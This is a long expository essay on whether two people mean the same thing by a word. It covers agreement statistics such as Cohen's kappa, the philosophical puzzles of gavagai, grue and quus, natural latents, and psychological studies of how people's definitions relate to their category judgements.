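Ruth and Karim agreed about a dozen activities. If they had chosen these at random, their agreement would have supported only a weak conclusion, that they disagree on less than about 22% of activities. But they chose activities that almost everyone calls sports, so their agreement does not support even that. The calculation holds only for cases from the same source as the sample. If Leila and Owen agree about 299 households on streets of family homes, they have learned little about whether they would agree on a street of student flats. The calculation also assumes that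 each case is a separate draw. Ruth and Karim would probably learn hardly more from twelve ball games than from two or three.

The formula also gives every case the same weight, which the parties may not want. Leila and Owen might disagree only about people with two addresses, who might make up fewer than 1% of residents. That level of agreement would be good enough for a count of the whole town, but useless for a study of nurses who work away from home during the week.

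### Correcting for chance

Two people can also agree because both of them say "yes" to nearly everything. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. If p₀ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

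For example, two judges each apply a term to 90 cases out of 100, and they give the same verdict on 86. This looks impressive. But if each had scattered 90 yeses and 10 noes at random, both would be expected to say "yes" to 81 cases (0.9 × 0.9) and "no" to one (0.1 × 0.1). So pₑ is 0.82, and

κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

The figure is so low because the judges hardly agree on what the term excludes. Both applied it to 83 cases and both withheld it from 3, and they differed on the other 14. Of the 17 cases that at least one judge rejected, both rejected only 3. If each judge had applied the term to 50 cases and they had still agreed on 86, kappa would have been 0.72.

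Kappa is undefined for Ruth and Karim's twelve cases. They said "yes" every time, so p₀ and pₑ are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. This seems right, because somebody who called everything a sport would have given the same answers. A useful test has to include cases that the parties are likely to reject.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judges. If a tester added cases that obviously fall outside the term, both judges would reject them and their kappa would rise, although neither had changed how they use the word. Kappas from different sets of cases are therefore not directly comparable.

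### Rabbits and rabbit stages

A larger or better sample would remove most of these worries. But some philosophers have argued that two meanings can fit all the evidence however long people go on testing. This is called underdetermination. Three famous examples, from Quine, Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke, are easy to confuse but support quite different conclusions.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to attached rabbit parts. A rabbit stage and attached rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, so a speaker would accept or reject "gavagai" in the same situations whichever of the three it applied to.

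Carnap's remedy does not work here, because an imagined rabbit also has stages and parts. The linguist might try pointing to the rabbit twice, a minute apart, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as before. It would be the same rabbit but a different stage. However, the linguist has to ask this in the speaker's language, and so must already have translated the word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same series as", we should expect a "yes" from someone talking about stages. Quine thinks we can always save an unusual translation of one word by adjusting the translations of others.

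The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine concludes from this that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct. This is a stronger claim than that a linguist can't know which is correct, and a lack of evidence would not normally establish it. Two theories about the interior of a distant star might fit everything that anyone will ever observe, and one of them could still be true. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) points out that Quine does not think claims about what a word refers to describe a natural relation that we can't observe. In his view, if behaviour and the physical facts leave the choice of translation open, there is nothing else for a translation to get right. Anyone who thinks that meaning involves something further, such as what speakers have in mind, can accept his point about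 the evidence and reject his conclusion.

The difference is also unlikely to matter to anyone outside philosophy. A visitor who asks for a gavagai stew will get the same dinner under any of Quine's translations. If the translations match in every situation where people speak and act, the parties' meanings are close enough for any practical purpose.

### Green and grue

Goodman's example comes from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) defines a grue object as one that is green until a chosen time t and blue from then on. Suppose t is the end of next year. Every emerald anyone has examined has been green, but this is also what we would have seen if emeralds were grue. Goodman asked why our observations entitle us to expect green emeralds rather than blue ones the year after next.

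The form of a word's definition does not show whether the word is suitable for making predictions. Some might object that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered this objection by introducing a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue before t and green thereafter. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define a green thing as one that is grue before t and bleen thereafter, and would complain that the definition of "green" mentions a time.

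Goodman's problem is about what we are entitled to believe. Emeralds will be one colour or the other whatever we expect. The example can be turned into one about meaning. Tom might apply "green" to green things until the end of next year and to blue things from then on. Ines could compare thousands of verdicts with him before then and find no difference, which is an extreme instance of drawing a sample from the wrong source. But, as with the emeralds, there would be a fact about how Tom was disposed to use the word. She could discover it by waiting, or by asking him now whether he would call a cloudless sky "green" the year after next.

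His answer would rule out only that oddity. He might have a different t in mind, or an equally strange understanding of "sky". Ines can rule out any one such possibility she thinks of, but she can't rule out all of them.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's example, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says "125". A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

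x ⊕ y = x + y, if x, y < 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic says that she ought to answer "5" if she wants to use "plus" as she did before. All her earlier answers are correct for both functions. Her new answer does not settle the matter either. She may have made a mistake about quus, and if we insist that she hasn't, the sceptic can propose a function that differs from addition only at some larger number. The sceptic can always do this, because there will be sums left however many she does.

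So far this resembles grue, but the sceptic is asking a different question. He grants that she remembers everything perfectly and has access to every fact about her behaviour and her mind that might be relevant. He then asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus. If she can't find one even under these conditions, he concludes, there isn't one. The argument is therefore usually read as being about whether there is any fact to know, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers dispute this reading. If neither of two people comparing their use of "plus" meant one function rather than another, their test would have nothing to discover, which is worse than being unable to find out whether they mean the same.

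The sceptic can ask the same question about the words of any general instruction she might have been following, such as to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. This is how Kripke understands Wittgenstein's paradox that any course of action can be interpreted as following a rule.

A more promising answer is that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum. Carnap would presumably have said something like this, since he identifies the intension of a word with a disposition to apply it. Kripke has three objections. Most numbers are too large for her to take in during her lifetime, so she has no disposition to add them. Some people also make systematic errors. If Smith always forgets to carry, he will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and we would like to say that he has added wrongly, not that he means some other function and has computed it correctly. Finally, a disposition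 concerns what she *would* answer, whereas what she means by "plus" seems to determine what she *should* answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exchange about the problem of large numbers. Simon Blackburn points out that an ordinary glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps a person is disposed to add enormous numbers in the same sense. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of object, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With a brain like that she could also outplay Magnus Carlsen, but we don't say she has the potential to be world chess champion. Boghossian's argument seems stronger, because a disposition she would have only if she were a completely different sort of being is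 poor evidence of what she means now.

Kripke presents the argument as one that struck him when reading Wittgenstein, and he calls its conclusion, that no word means anything, "insane and intolerable". The conclusion also undermines itself, because if it were true, the words that state it would mean nothing. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker consider this reason enough to dismiss the argument as absurd. But showing that the conclusion must be wrong does not identify the faulty step, which most writers on quus have tried to find.

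### Community practice

Kripke suggests, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we stop looking for the missing fact and ask when people are entitled to say that somebody means plus. They may say it of Jones if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones, and if he is not often bizarrely wrong. In an example adapted from Wittgenstein, a customer gives a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples", and the grocer recites the numbers up to five, handing over an apple at each one. This exchange is enough to justify either of them in saying that they both mean five by "five".

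On this view, agreement on cases entitles us to treat each other as meaning the same thing, but it is not evidence of a hidden fact about meaning. The view also explains how one person can be wrong about a word. Someone who grew up alone on an island could check a use of "green" only against what seemed right to him, but a member of a community can be corrected by the others. Kripke thinks this is why Wittgenstein rejected the idea of a private language.

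Kripke's appeal to the community restores the everyday practice of the behavioural test and our right to rely on it. It does not restore a fact about which function Jones meant, and Kripke does not intend it to. Blackburn objects that the community is no better off than the individual. Its members have also done only finitely many sums, and all their answers fit some function that differs from addition at a number none of them has reached. If everyone in the community would answer "5" on reaching that number, nobody would be there to correct them.

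Baker and Hacker reject the appeal to a community too. They argue that following a rule requires regular practice over time, which a person alone on an island could have, and that the paradox arises only if we assume that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. On that assumption, each interpretation would need another to explain how to apply it. John McDowell gives a similar diagnosis. If they are right, a trained adder goes from "68 + 57" to "125" without having to choose between plus and quus, and the sceptic is wrong to see a gap between the rule and its application. This defends our ordinary confidence that we mean something, but it may not answer the sceptic's question, since we can still ask what makes "125" the correct answer for someone with that training.

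### Lewis's natural properties

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis argues that facts about the world make some meanings better candidates than others. Some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them really resemble one another, as green things do and grue things do not. Likewise, adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. In Lewis's words, "quadding is worse by a disjunction". If a speaker's use fits two meanings, the more natural one is the better candidate for what she meant.

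This would supply the fact that Kripke's sceptic said was missing, one that makes it true that she meant plus. It also breaks the symmetry between "green" and "grue", since naturalness does not depend on which words people learn first. But Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both the resemblance between physical things and the difference between mathematical functions. A person also normally knows that she means plus without working out which of the available functions is most natural. If naturalness settles what she means, it is hard to see how she could know this without working that out.

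Lewis's proposal is most convincing for "green". It might also favour rabbits over rabbit stages, if whole animals are more natural than slices of their lives. But it would probably not decide between Ruth's and Karim's definitions of "sport", because both group activities by what people happen to care about. It also provides no new test, so two people who want to know whether they agree about a case still have to ask each other.

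### Shared human biases

Quine mentioned a more practical reply. In a passage reproduced in *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, he says that a linguist who settles on "rabbit" assumes the speaker is "enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits". This is a reasonable assumption to make about other people, though Quine meant it as a criticism. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. They could hardly do so if they had to eliminate every logically possible meaning, so they must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard the word.

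The probabilities show how much depends on this. Let E be a long run of agreements that Tom would have produced whether he meant green or grue. By Bayes' theorem,

P(grue | E) / P(green | E) = [P(grue) / P(green)] × [P(E | grue) / P(E | green)]

Both meanings predict the agreements equally well, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If Ines thought at the start that Tom was a million times more likely to mean green than grue, she should still think so after 299 agreements. She is confident because people with similar brains and upbringings don't pick up words like "grue". The agreements help rule out the mistakes that people do make, especially if the speakers know what these are and choose cases that would expose them.

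So despite Goodman's problem, shared biases let people know, or at least have well-founded confidence, that they mean the same thing. These biases also make Quine's unusual translations less likely as descriptions of how people think, though he would deny that this creates a fact about reference. Kripke's sceptic can accept that all human beings are inclined to say "125" and still ask what makes it the right answer. The reply from shared biases also depends on how similar the parties are. Wentworth and Lorell note that neural networks seem to represent many concepts that people recognise, but researchers have to discover this, whereas people can usually assume it safely of one another.

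### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether two reasoners could have some guarantee that they share a concept without being alike. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Each model contains a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe, such as the bias of a die. Alice would like to know that her latent, Λᴬ, is a function of Bob's, Λᴮ, so that anyone who had the value of Λᴮ could work out Λᴬ.

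The theorem concerns two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and makes two assumptions. One is agreement on observables, which means that both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ) = P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ)

The other is mediation. Each person's latent has to account for everything that connects the two parts, so that once its value is known, one part carries no further information about the other:

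P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Bob may use any latent that meets this condition, however strange. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of translating hers into his if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either part on its own is enough to determine it:

Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

They call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Temperature is their standard example. If X₁ and X₂ are well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium, we can find the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one portion from the detailed state of the other. If Bob's latent accounts for everything the two portions have in common, it must determine the temperature, even if he describes the gas in a vocabulary Alice has never heard of.

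The proof is short. Once Bob's latent has a particular value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. So Bob's latent fixes the value of Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could equally have used X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ too.

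Few concepts satisfy these conditions exactly, but the result still holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met. Wentworth and Lorell consider an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The two medians are nearly always the same unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

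This limits one kind of underdetermination. Two models that make the same predictions can still differ internally, but not in every way. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observations, each latent determines the other. This doesn't show that they mean the same thing by a word. Temperatures in Celsius determine temperatures in Fahrenheit, and someone who swapped "hot" and "cold" would have a latent that translates perfectly into ours. The presence of a rabbit also determines the presence of a rabbit stage, and vice versa, so mutual determination doesn't rule out Quine's rival translations. Wentworth and Lorell say that the parties would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

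The theorem does not solve Goodman's problem either, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂. Ines and Tom could only estimate whether they agree this fully from the cases they have compared so far. None of those cases comes from the year after next, when Tom's odd use of "green" would show.

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some common quantity and are independent given that quantity. This is plausible for the temperature of a gas, but nobody has shown it for "sport". Ruth's and Karim's concepts may each pick out a real pattern in how people spend their weekends without either being a function of the other.

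## Whether people follow their own definitions

Ruth defines a sport as a contest with rules and a winner. Karim can use her definition to predict what she will call a sport only if she applies it to new activities. She might instead judge activities by how much they remind her of football and tennis, and come up with a definition only when asked. In that case, two people could compare definitions carefully and learn little about how either uses the word. Psychologists have investigated this by asking the same people to define a term and to judge what it covers.

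### How much people's answers change

People's answers can't closely match their definitions, or anything else, if they change a lot from week to week, so we first need to know how stable the answers are. *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (Hampton and Passanisi, 2016) reviews several experiments on this stability. McCloskey and Glucksberg (*Natural categories*, 1978) asked students to classify lists of items, many of them borderline, and repeated the task a month later. The students changed some of their answers but agreed with their own earlier ones considerably more than with each other's. The same was true of the students who judged typicality for Barsalou. Hampton adds that the consistency of each of these students' judgments fell over the first 24 hours and then levelled off.

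The psychologist Francis Bellezza had people list members of a category or write definitions, then do the same task again a week later. For the lists, people's consistency with themselves was 0.69 and their agreement with other people was 0.44. For the definitions, both figures were lower, at 0.48 and 0.22. Someone who defined "sport" again after a week might mention different features without having changed their mind. So when two people's definitions differ, part of the difference may come from what happened to occur to each of them that day.

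### Comparing people in pairs

Most theories of concepts assume that people use features to classify things. If Ines thinks exertion is the most important feature of a sport, she should find hiking more typical than darts, while somebody who thinks skill is more important should find darts more typical. Two people who agree about which features matter should therefore tend to agree about which sports are typical. Hampton and Passanisi tested this prediction.

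In the first study, students at a university in Sicily rated how typical 12 items were of each of six categories: insects, sports, fish, tools, science and vegetables. For each category, they also rated how important 12 features, such as "requires specific skills" for sports, were in deciding whether something belonged. Two weeks later they did both tasks again. In both tasks, a student's ratings on the two occasions correlated at about 0.6, and two different students' ratings at about 0.35.

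Averages hide this disagreement. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r on average, the reliability of the mean rating of n people is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 students whose typicality ratings correlate at 0.37, this comes to 0.92. The class's average ratings would rank sports reliably, although two students picked at random would agree only loosely. Published ratings of how typical a robin is of birds are averages of this kind, and they are a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

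The researchers then measured how alike each pair of students was. For students i and j, let Tᵢⱼ be the correlation between their typicality ratings in a category, and Fᵢⱼ the correlation between their ratings of its features. The 20 students in the final sample made 190 pairs. If typicality judgements depend on which features people consider important, pairs with a high T should tend to have a high F:

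corr(Tᵢⱼ, Fᵢⱼ) > 0, over all pairs of students

This correlation averaged 0.07 across the six categories. Random answers would also have made it low, but the pattern of resemblances was fairly stable. Pairs who gave similar typicality ratings the first time tended to do so again two weeks later. The correlation between the two sets of T values was 0.28, and for the F values it was 0.33.

Even the figure of 0.07 overstated how closely T and F were related. A careless student's answers resemble nobody else's on either task, so a few such students could make T and F rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to sports or fish. As a control, the researchers compared T in one category with F in another, such as typicality for fish with features of tools, and got 0.09, slightly more than the 0.07 within the same category.

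They had also excluded five students they suspected of copying. One pair's typicality ratings correlated at 0.98 or more in five of the six categories. Including these students raised the two figures to 0.15 and 0.17 but did not change the conclusion.

Four more samples gave much the same result:

| Sample | Procedure | Same category | Different categories (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, 20 students | Both tasks in one session, repeated after two weeks | 0.07 | 0.09 |
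| Study 2A, 29 students | One task in each of two sessions | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Study 2B, 28 students | Same as 2A | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| Study 3, 23 students | Rankings instead of ratings, with more specific instructions | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Study 4, 25 students | In English, ten categories, with borderline cases and non-members | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Only Study 3 came close to a significant difference. Hampton and Passanisi calculated a 90% chance that at least one of the first four samples would detect an increase over the control as small as 0.07. The average increase was 0.007.

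Hampton suggests that students draw on separate stores of knowledge when they judge examples of a term and when they judge which features matter to it. When they judge whether snooker or wrestling is the better example of a sport, they may go by remembered examples and how much these resemble one another. When they judge whether exercise or skill matters more, Hampton speculates, they may think of what they have heard or read about the value of sport. On this view, people's definitions are sincere and fairly stable but do not control how they classify things.

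One reason to hesitate before accepting this is that the researchers deliberately picked moderately typical items, since everybody agrees about the extremes. Across a wider set of 24 items per category, the features an item had predicted its typicality well, with an average correlation of 0.80. Across the 12 items in the first two studies, the average was 0.52, and for science it was only 0.19. If a list of features hardly explains which sciences seem typical, people's opinions about those features will not explain it either. But for fish the correlation was 0.90, and similar opinions about features were hardly more helpful there.

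The other reason is that typicality is not the same as membership. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that typical items were usually the ones people included in a category. Some animals were exceptions. People rated bats as moderately typical of birds, but very few called them birds, and they treated whales and dolphins similarly in relation to fish. Students asked which features decide whether something is a bird may have thought about feathers, and then judged typicality by whether the animal flies. Study 4 partly met this objection by having participants place each item on a single scale from unrelated, through the boundary of the category, to highly typical, but it did not ask them for a yes-or-no judgement of membership.

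### Predicting a person's verdicts from her own list

Djalal, Hampton and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship between Extensions and Intensions in Categorization*, asked people for yes-or-no judgements about what belonged in a category. Sixteen Dutch-speaking adults listed the properties of eight categories, including fruit, guitars and vehicles, as if explaining each word to somebody who did not know it. For each category, they then clicked on which of 15 pictures they thought belonged. Across pairs of people, the similarity of their lists again had almost no correlation with the similarity of their choices (0.03 and −0.07, using two measures of list similarity).

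The researchers then tried a more direct test. Four other people judged whether each property applied to each picture. If Pᵢ is the set of properties that person i listed, and a(p, x) is the number of judges who said that property p applied to picture x, the picture's score for that person is

Sᵢ(x) = Σ a(p, x), summed over every p in Pᵢ

For example, if somebody listed only "sweet" and "grows on trees" for fruit, and all four judges said that both applied to a picture of a cherry, the picture would score 8 for that person. A statistical model used these scores, along with a second set based on the properties that only other participants had listed, to predict which pictures the person had accepted.

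A person's own list helped to predict her verdicts, but any sensible list might have done so, because most people mention similar things about fruit. The researchers therefore paired each person's list with somebody else's verdicts and ran the model again, repeating this with 1,000 different shuffles. In nearly 99% of the shuffles, a person's list had less weight in predicting the other person's verdicts than in predicting her own.

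The properties a person had *not* listed predicted her verdicts even better than those she had. One likely reason is that people forget to mention some of the features they use, which would also help explain why Bellezza's participants gave such different definitions a week later. For a second study, with 75 people in the final analysis, Djalal and colleagues supplied between 34 and 39 properties for each of three categories and asked which were true of it. The comparison of pairs still found almost nothing (0.03 and 0.06). But in every shuffle, people's own choices predicted their verdicts better than other people's choices did, and the properties they rejected no longer contributed significantly.

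People may therefore recognise the features they rely on more easily than they can recall them, although the two studies also differed in their categories and materials. If so, Karim would learn more by asking Ruth which conditions on a list she accepts than by asking her to define "sport" from scratch. The shuffles show that the link is unlikely to be due to chance, but they do not measure its strength, so they do not show how much more he would learn.

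### How both results can hold

Djalal and colleagues point out that people who share a criterion may disagree about which things meet it. Ines and Tom both define "sport" as requiring exertion, but only Tom thinks that a chess tournament provides it. Ruth and Karim define "sport" differently and agree about a dozen activities. All four are following their own definitions. The same data can therefore show a link between each person's definition and their judgements, but no link between sharing a definition and agreeing about cases.

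Noise is another part of the explanation. A measure that correlates only weakly with itself two weeks later cannot correlate strongly with anything else. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(r_T × r_F)

Here r_T and r_F are the reliabilities of the T and F values. Djalal and colleagues apply this correction to Hampton and Passanisi's results and get an average of 0.35, which would be a modest link. That is probably too high, because they appear to have used the reliability of a single session. Hampton and Passanisi averaged each student's ratings over two sessions before comparing the tasks, which made the ratings more reliable. With the reliabilities reported for the averaged ratings, the 0.07 in Study 1 becomes about 0.15 and the 0.15 in Study 3 becomes about 0.27. The correction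 also does not remove the general resemblance between students that the control detected.

The direct test is better evidence of whether people follow their own definitions, and it suggests that they do to some extent. But two people who compare definitions usually want to know whether they will agree about cases, and the comparison of pairs is closer to a test of that. For borderline items, the similarity of two students' opinions about features barely predicted whether they would judge the items alike. Comparing full definitions might predict agreement better than comparing ratings, because a definition specifies which conditions must be met, not just which matter more.

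Hampton reports a further study with Passanisi in which 188 students in Sicily ranked both the examples and the features of one category, sports or fish, before moving on to the other. Doing the two tasks in succession might be expected to lead people to connect them. Half of the students were also told about both tasks at the start and asked to do the second in the light of the first. For instance, students in this group who began with the features were told to judge typicality by the features they had just chosen as most important.

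With ordinary instructions, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.25 for sports and 0.29 for fish, compared with 0.16 for the control. Chance might produce differences of about this size, since the correlations had a standard deviation of roughly 0.09. The special instructions did not raise either correlation, which was 0.24 for fish and dropped to 0.03 for sports, below the control of 0.12. Hampton has no explanation for the drop and calls for a study with more categories. The other follow-up in his chapter is the first of the two studies by Djalal and colleagues, so it is not additional evidence.

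### Biologists on "behaviour"

Students have little reason to think about what makes something a vegetable, but scientists might be expected to do better with the central term of their own field. In *Behavioural biologists do not agree on what constitutes behaviour*, Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009) found more than 25 different published definitions of "behaviour" and then surveyed members of three scientific societies. Of the 174 people whose answers they analysed, 124 called themselves professionals in behavioural biology.

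The respondents first judged 20 possible examples of behaviour. Nearly all accepted a spider building a web, and few accepted a frog orbiting the Sun with the rest of the Earth. They then said whether they agreed with 13 general statements, such as that behaviour always involves movement. The researchers counted a contradiction whenever a respondent accepted an example and also agreed with a statement that ruled it out.

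Of the respondents, 52% contradicted themselves at least once, and 26% did so at least twice. The rate among professionals was similar, at 51%. For example, 24 people agreed that behaviour is always carried out by muscles. Of these, 18 had counted a sponge pumping water to gather food as behaviour, although sponges have no muscles, and 17 had counted a person deciding to do nothing tomorrow if it rains. Another 23 people said that only animals behave but counted algae swimming towards nutrients as behaviour.

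These biologists contradicted general statements that the researchers had supplied, not definitions they had written themselves. Several of the statements included the word "always" or "only", so it is hard to excuse the biologists by saying they meant them as claims about what is normal, as people do when they agree that chairs are furniture but make an exception for car seats. Some may have been mistaken about the examples. A person who believes that sponges have muscles can accept the sponge without breaking any rule, though this seems unlikely to explain many errors among biologists.

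The 52% is the share of people who contradicted themselves at least once, not the share of judgements that broke a rule. With 20 examples and 13 statements, each person had many chances to slip. But Levitis and colleagues left out contradictions they considered debatable, and including those would have raised the figure to nearly 90%.

Levitis and colleagues then wrote their own definition, based largely on the survey. It defines behaviour as the internally coordinated responses of whole organisms, or groups of them, to stimuli, excluding changes more easily understood as development. The definition still conflicts with some popular answers. For example, about 80% of respondents had counted the decision to do nothing if it rains as behaviour, but the definition excludes it. The researchers thought it illogical to count thinking as behaviour while excluding other internal processes, such as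 hormonal signalling. They also admitted that their definition does not settle whether a heart beating harder after a nightmare is behaviour.

They could make these choices because they had noticed the conflicts and had time to think about them. The survey respondents had no such opportunity, and neither did the students in the experiments, who rated or sorted items without anyone questioning their answers. If a biologist says that only animals behave but also that algae do, a colleague could point out the conflict in conversation, and she would have to give up one of the two claims. But the colleague would first have to suspect a problem, and people tend to overestimate how many others share their understanding of a word.

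## Whether people notice that they differ

Ruth and Karim agreed about a dozen sports without discovering that they define "sport" differently, because neither had a reason to ask. Several experiments suggest that this is common, since people tend to assume that others would answer as they do. In one experiment, 44% of people said that a seal resembles a whale more than a penguin, and they thought 75% of people would agree with them (Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2022, *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?*).

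### Penguins, seals and whales

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people to make judgements of this kind, half of them about animals and half about American politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians in the set twice. For each pair, they chose the one more similar to the target and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

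People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not choosing at random. Marti and colleagues put the corresponding figure for two different people at 50% on average, and at between 33% and 62% for individual words. They take this to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree, but that can't be quite right. If a share p of people choose one of two options, the chance that two people picked at random agree is

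p² + (1 − p)²

This is never less than 50%, so no word could score 33%. For the seal question, where p is 0.44, it is about 51%. The reported figures must measure something other than simple agreement, and the researchers' main analysis is a better guide to how much people differ.

In that analysis, they used a statistical model to sort people into groups whose members answered alike, without fixing the number of groups in advance. A single group would be simple but would predict individual answers badly. A separate group for each person would fit the answers perfectly and explain nothing. To favour simplicity, the model starts by giving any division of n people into k groups, with sizes x₁ to xₖ, the probability

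P(x₁, …, xₖ) = [Γ(θ) θᵏ / Γ(n + θ)] × Γ(x₁) × … × Γ(xₖ)

For whole numbers, Γ(x) is (x − 1)!, and the researchers set θ to 1. With three people, the prior probability of one shared group is then 1/3, and that of three separate groups is 1/6. If the people's answers differ enough, three separate groups can become more probable than one.

The model also has to allow for people with the same concept sometimes giving different answers. The researchers set a noise parameter, α, to 0.16, so two members of a group agree on a question with probability (1 + α)/(1 + 2α), or about 0.88. That is how often a person gave the same answer when asked the same question twice.

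With only about 90 people for each word, the sample would probably miss some of the rarer groups. To estimate how many, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If S groups appear among n people, and f₁ of the groups have one member and f₂ have two, the basic estimate of the total is

S + [(n − 1)/n] × f₁²/(2f₂)

If 100 people fall into ten groups, including four with one member and two with two members, the estimated total number of groups is about 14. The estimate is higher than ten because so many one-member groups suggest that a larger sample would include more groups.

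The model produced between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. Using a refined version of the ecologists' estimate, Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. They got similar numbers in a second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful.

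The chance that two people belong to the same group ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. This chance is a better guide to how often two people differ than the number of variants, because most of these variants could be rare.

All these estimates rely on the 88%, which comes from repeating questions within a single session. People may have remembered their first answers, and in the experiments Hampton reviewed, people became less consistent with themselves over the first 24 hours. Some differences between people that the model treats as stable may therefore be temporary. But the researchers think their estimates are too low, because 36 questions about a word can't reveal every difference.

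The results about awareness do not depend on the model. People expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Most believed they were in the majority even when practically nobody shared their answer. Their guesses rose reliably only for answers that more than about 80% of people gave.

Two thirds is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about a question. If 79% of people choose one option and 21% the other, the average person agrees with two thirds of the others. But people had little idea which questions were divisive, and they would need to know that to decide when a check is worthwhile.

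### Beliefs about penguins or the meaning of "penguin"

People who disagree about whether penguins are noisy may still mean the same thing by "penguin". Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* makes this point about the experiment and adds that nobody confuses penguins with albatrosses. In Rey's terms, these people may share a concept and differ only in their conceptions, like Joanna and Katy, who disagree about whether snakes are slimy. Marti and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have understood the adjectives differently, so a disagreement about whether seals are graceful could be about the meaning of "graceful".

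One way to test this objection is to ask people where a word applies instead of what the thing is like. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd had already done this with 104 people in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (2019). Half the participants judged ten common words, deciding, for example, whether dusk is day or night, whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, and whether the top surface in an upside-down house is a ceiling or a floor. The other half judged ten political words, such as "justice". With a similar model, the researchers found about five groups for each word. Participants again overestimated how many others would agree with them, and their second most common guess was that everybody would.

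These people differed over extensions, so the objection has less force here. But the researchers chose cases they expected to divide people, and describe the result as a rough estimate of the maximum variation. Some of the political answers also depend on people's opinions. Two people who disagree about whether executing a guilty man is justice may mean the same thing by "justice" and disagree about the death penalty.

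Another test is whether people still differ about clear cases. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, had people adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Each person changed one feature, such as the mouth or the eyebrows, and the next person continued from there. Another 684 people then used sliders to rate how well the faces fitted six emotions. They disagreed most about whether a face was positive or negative for the ambiguous faces, but their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones.

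Liu and colleagues conclude that people's concepts of an emotion can differ even where its boundary is not in question. They adjusted for some people using more of a slider's range than others. But a slider measures how happy a face looks, so two people who would both call a face happy can still put the slider in different places. This is closer to a difference in typicality than to a disagreement about whether the word applies.

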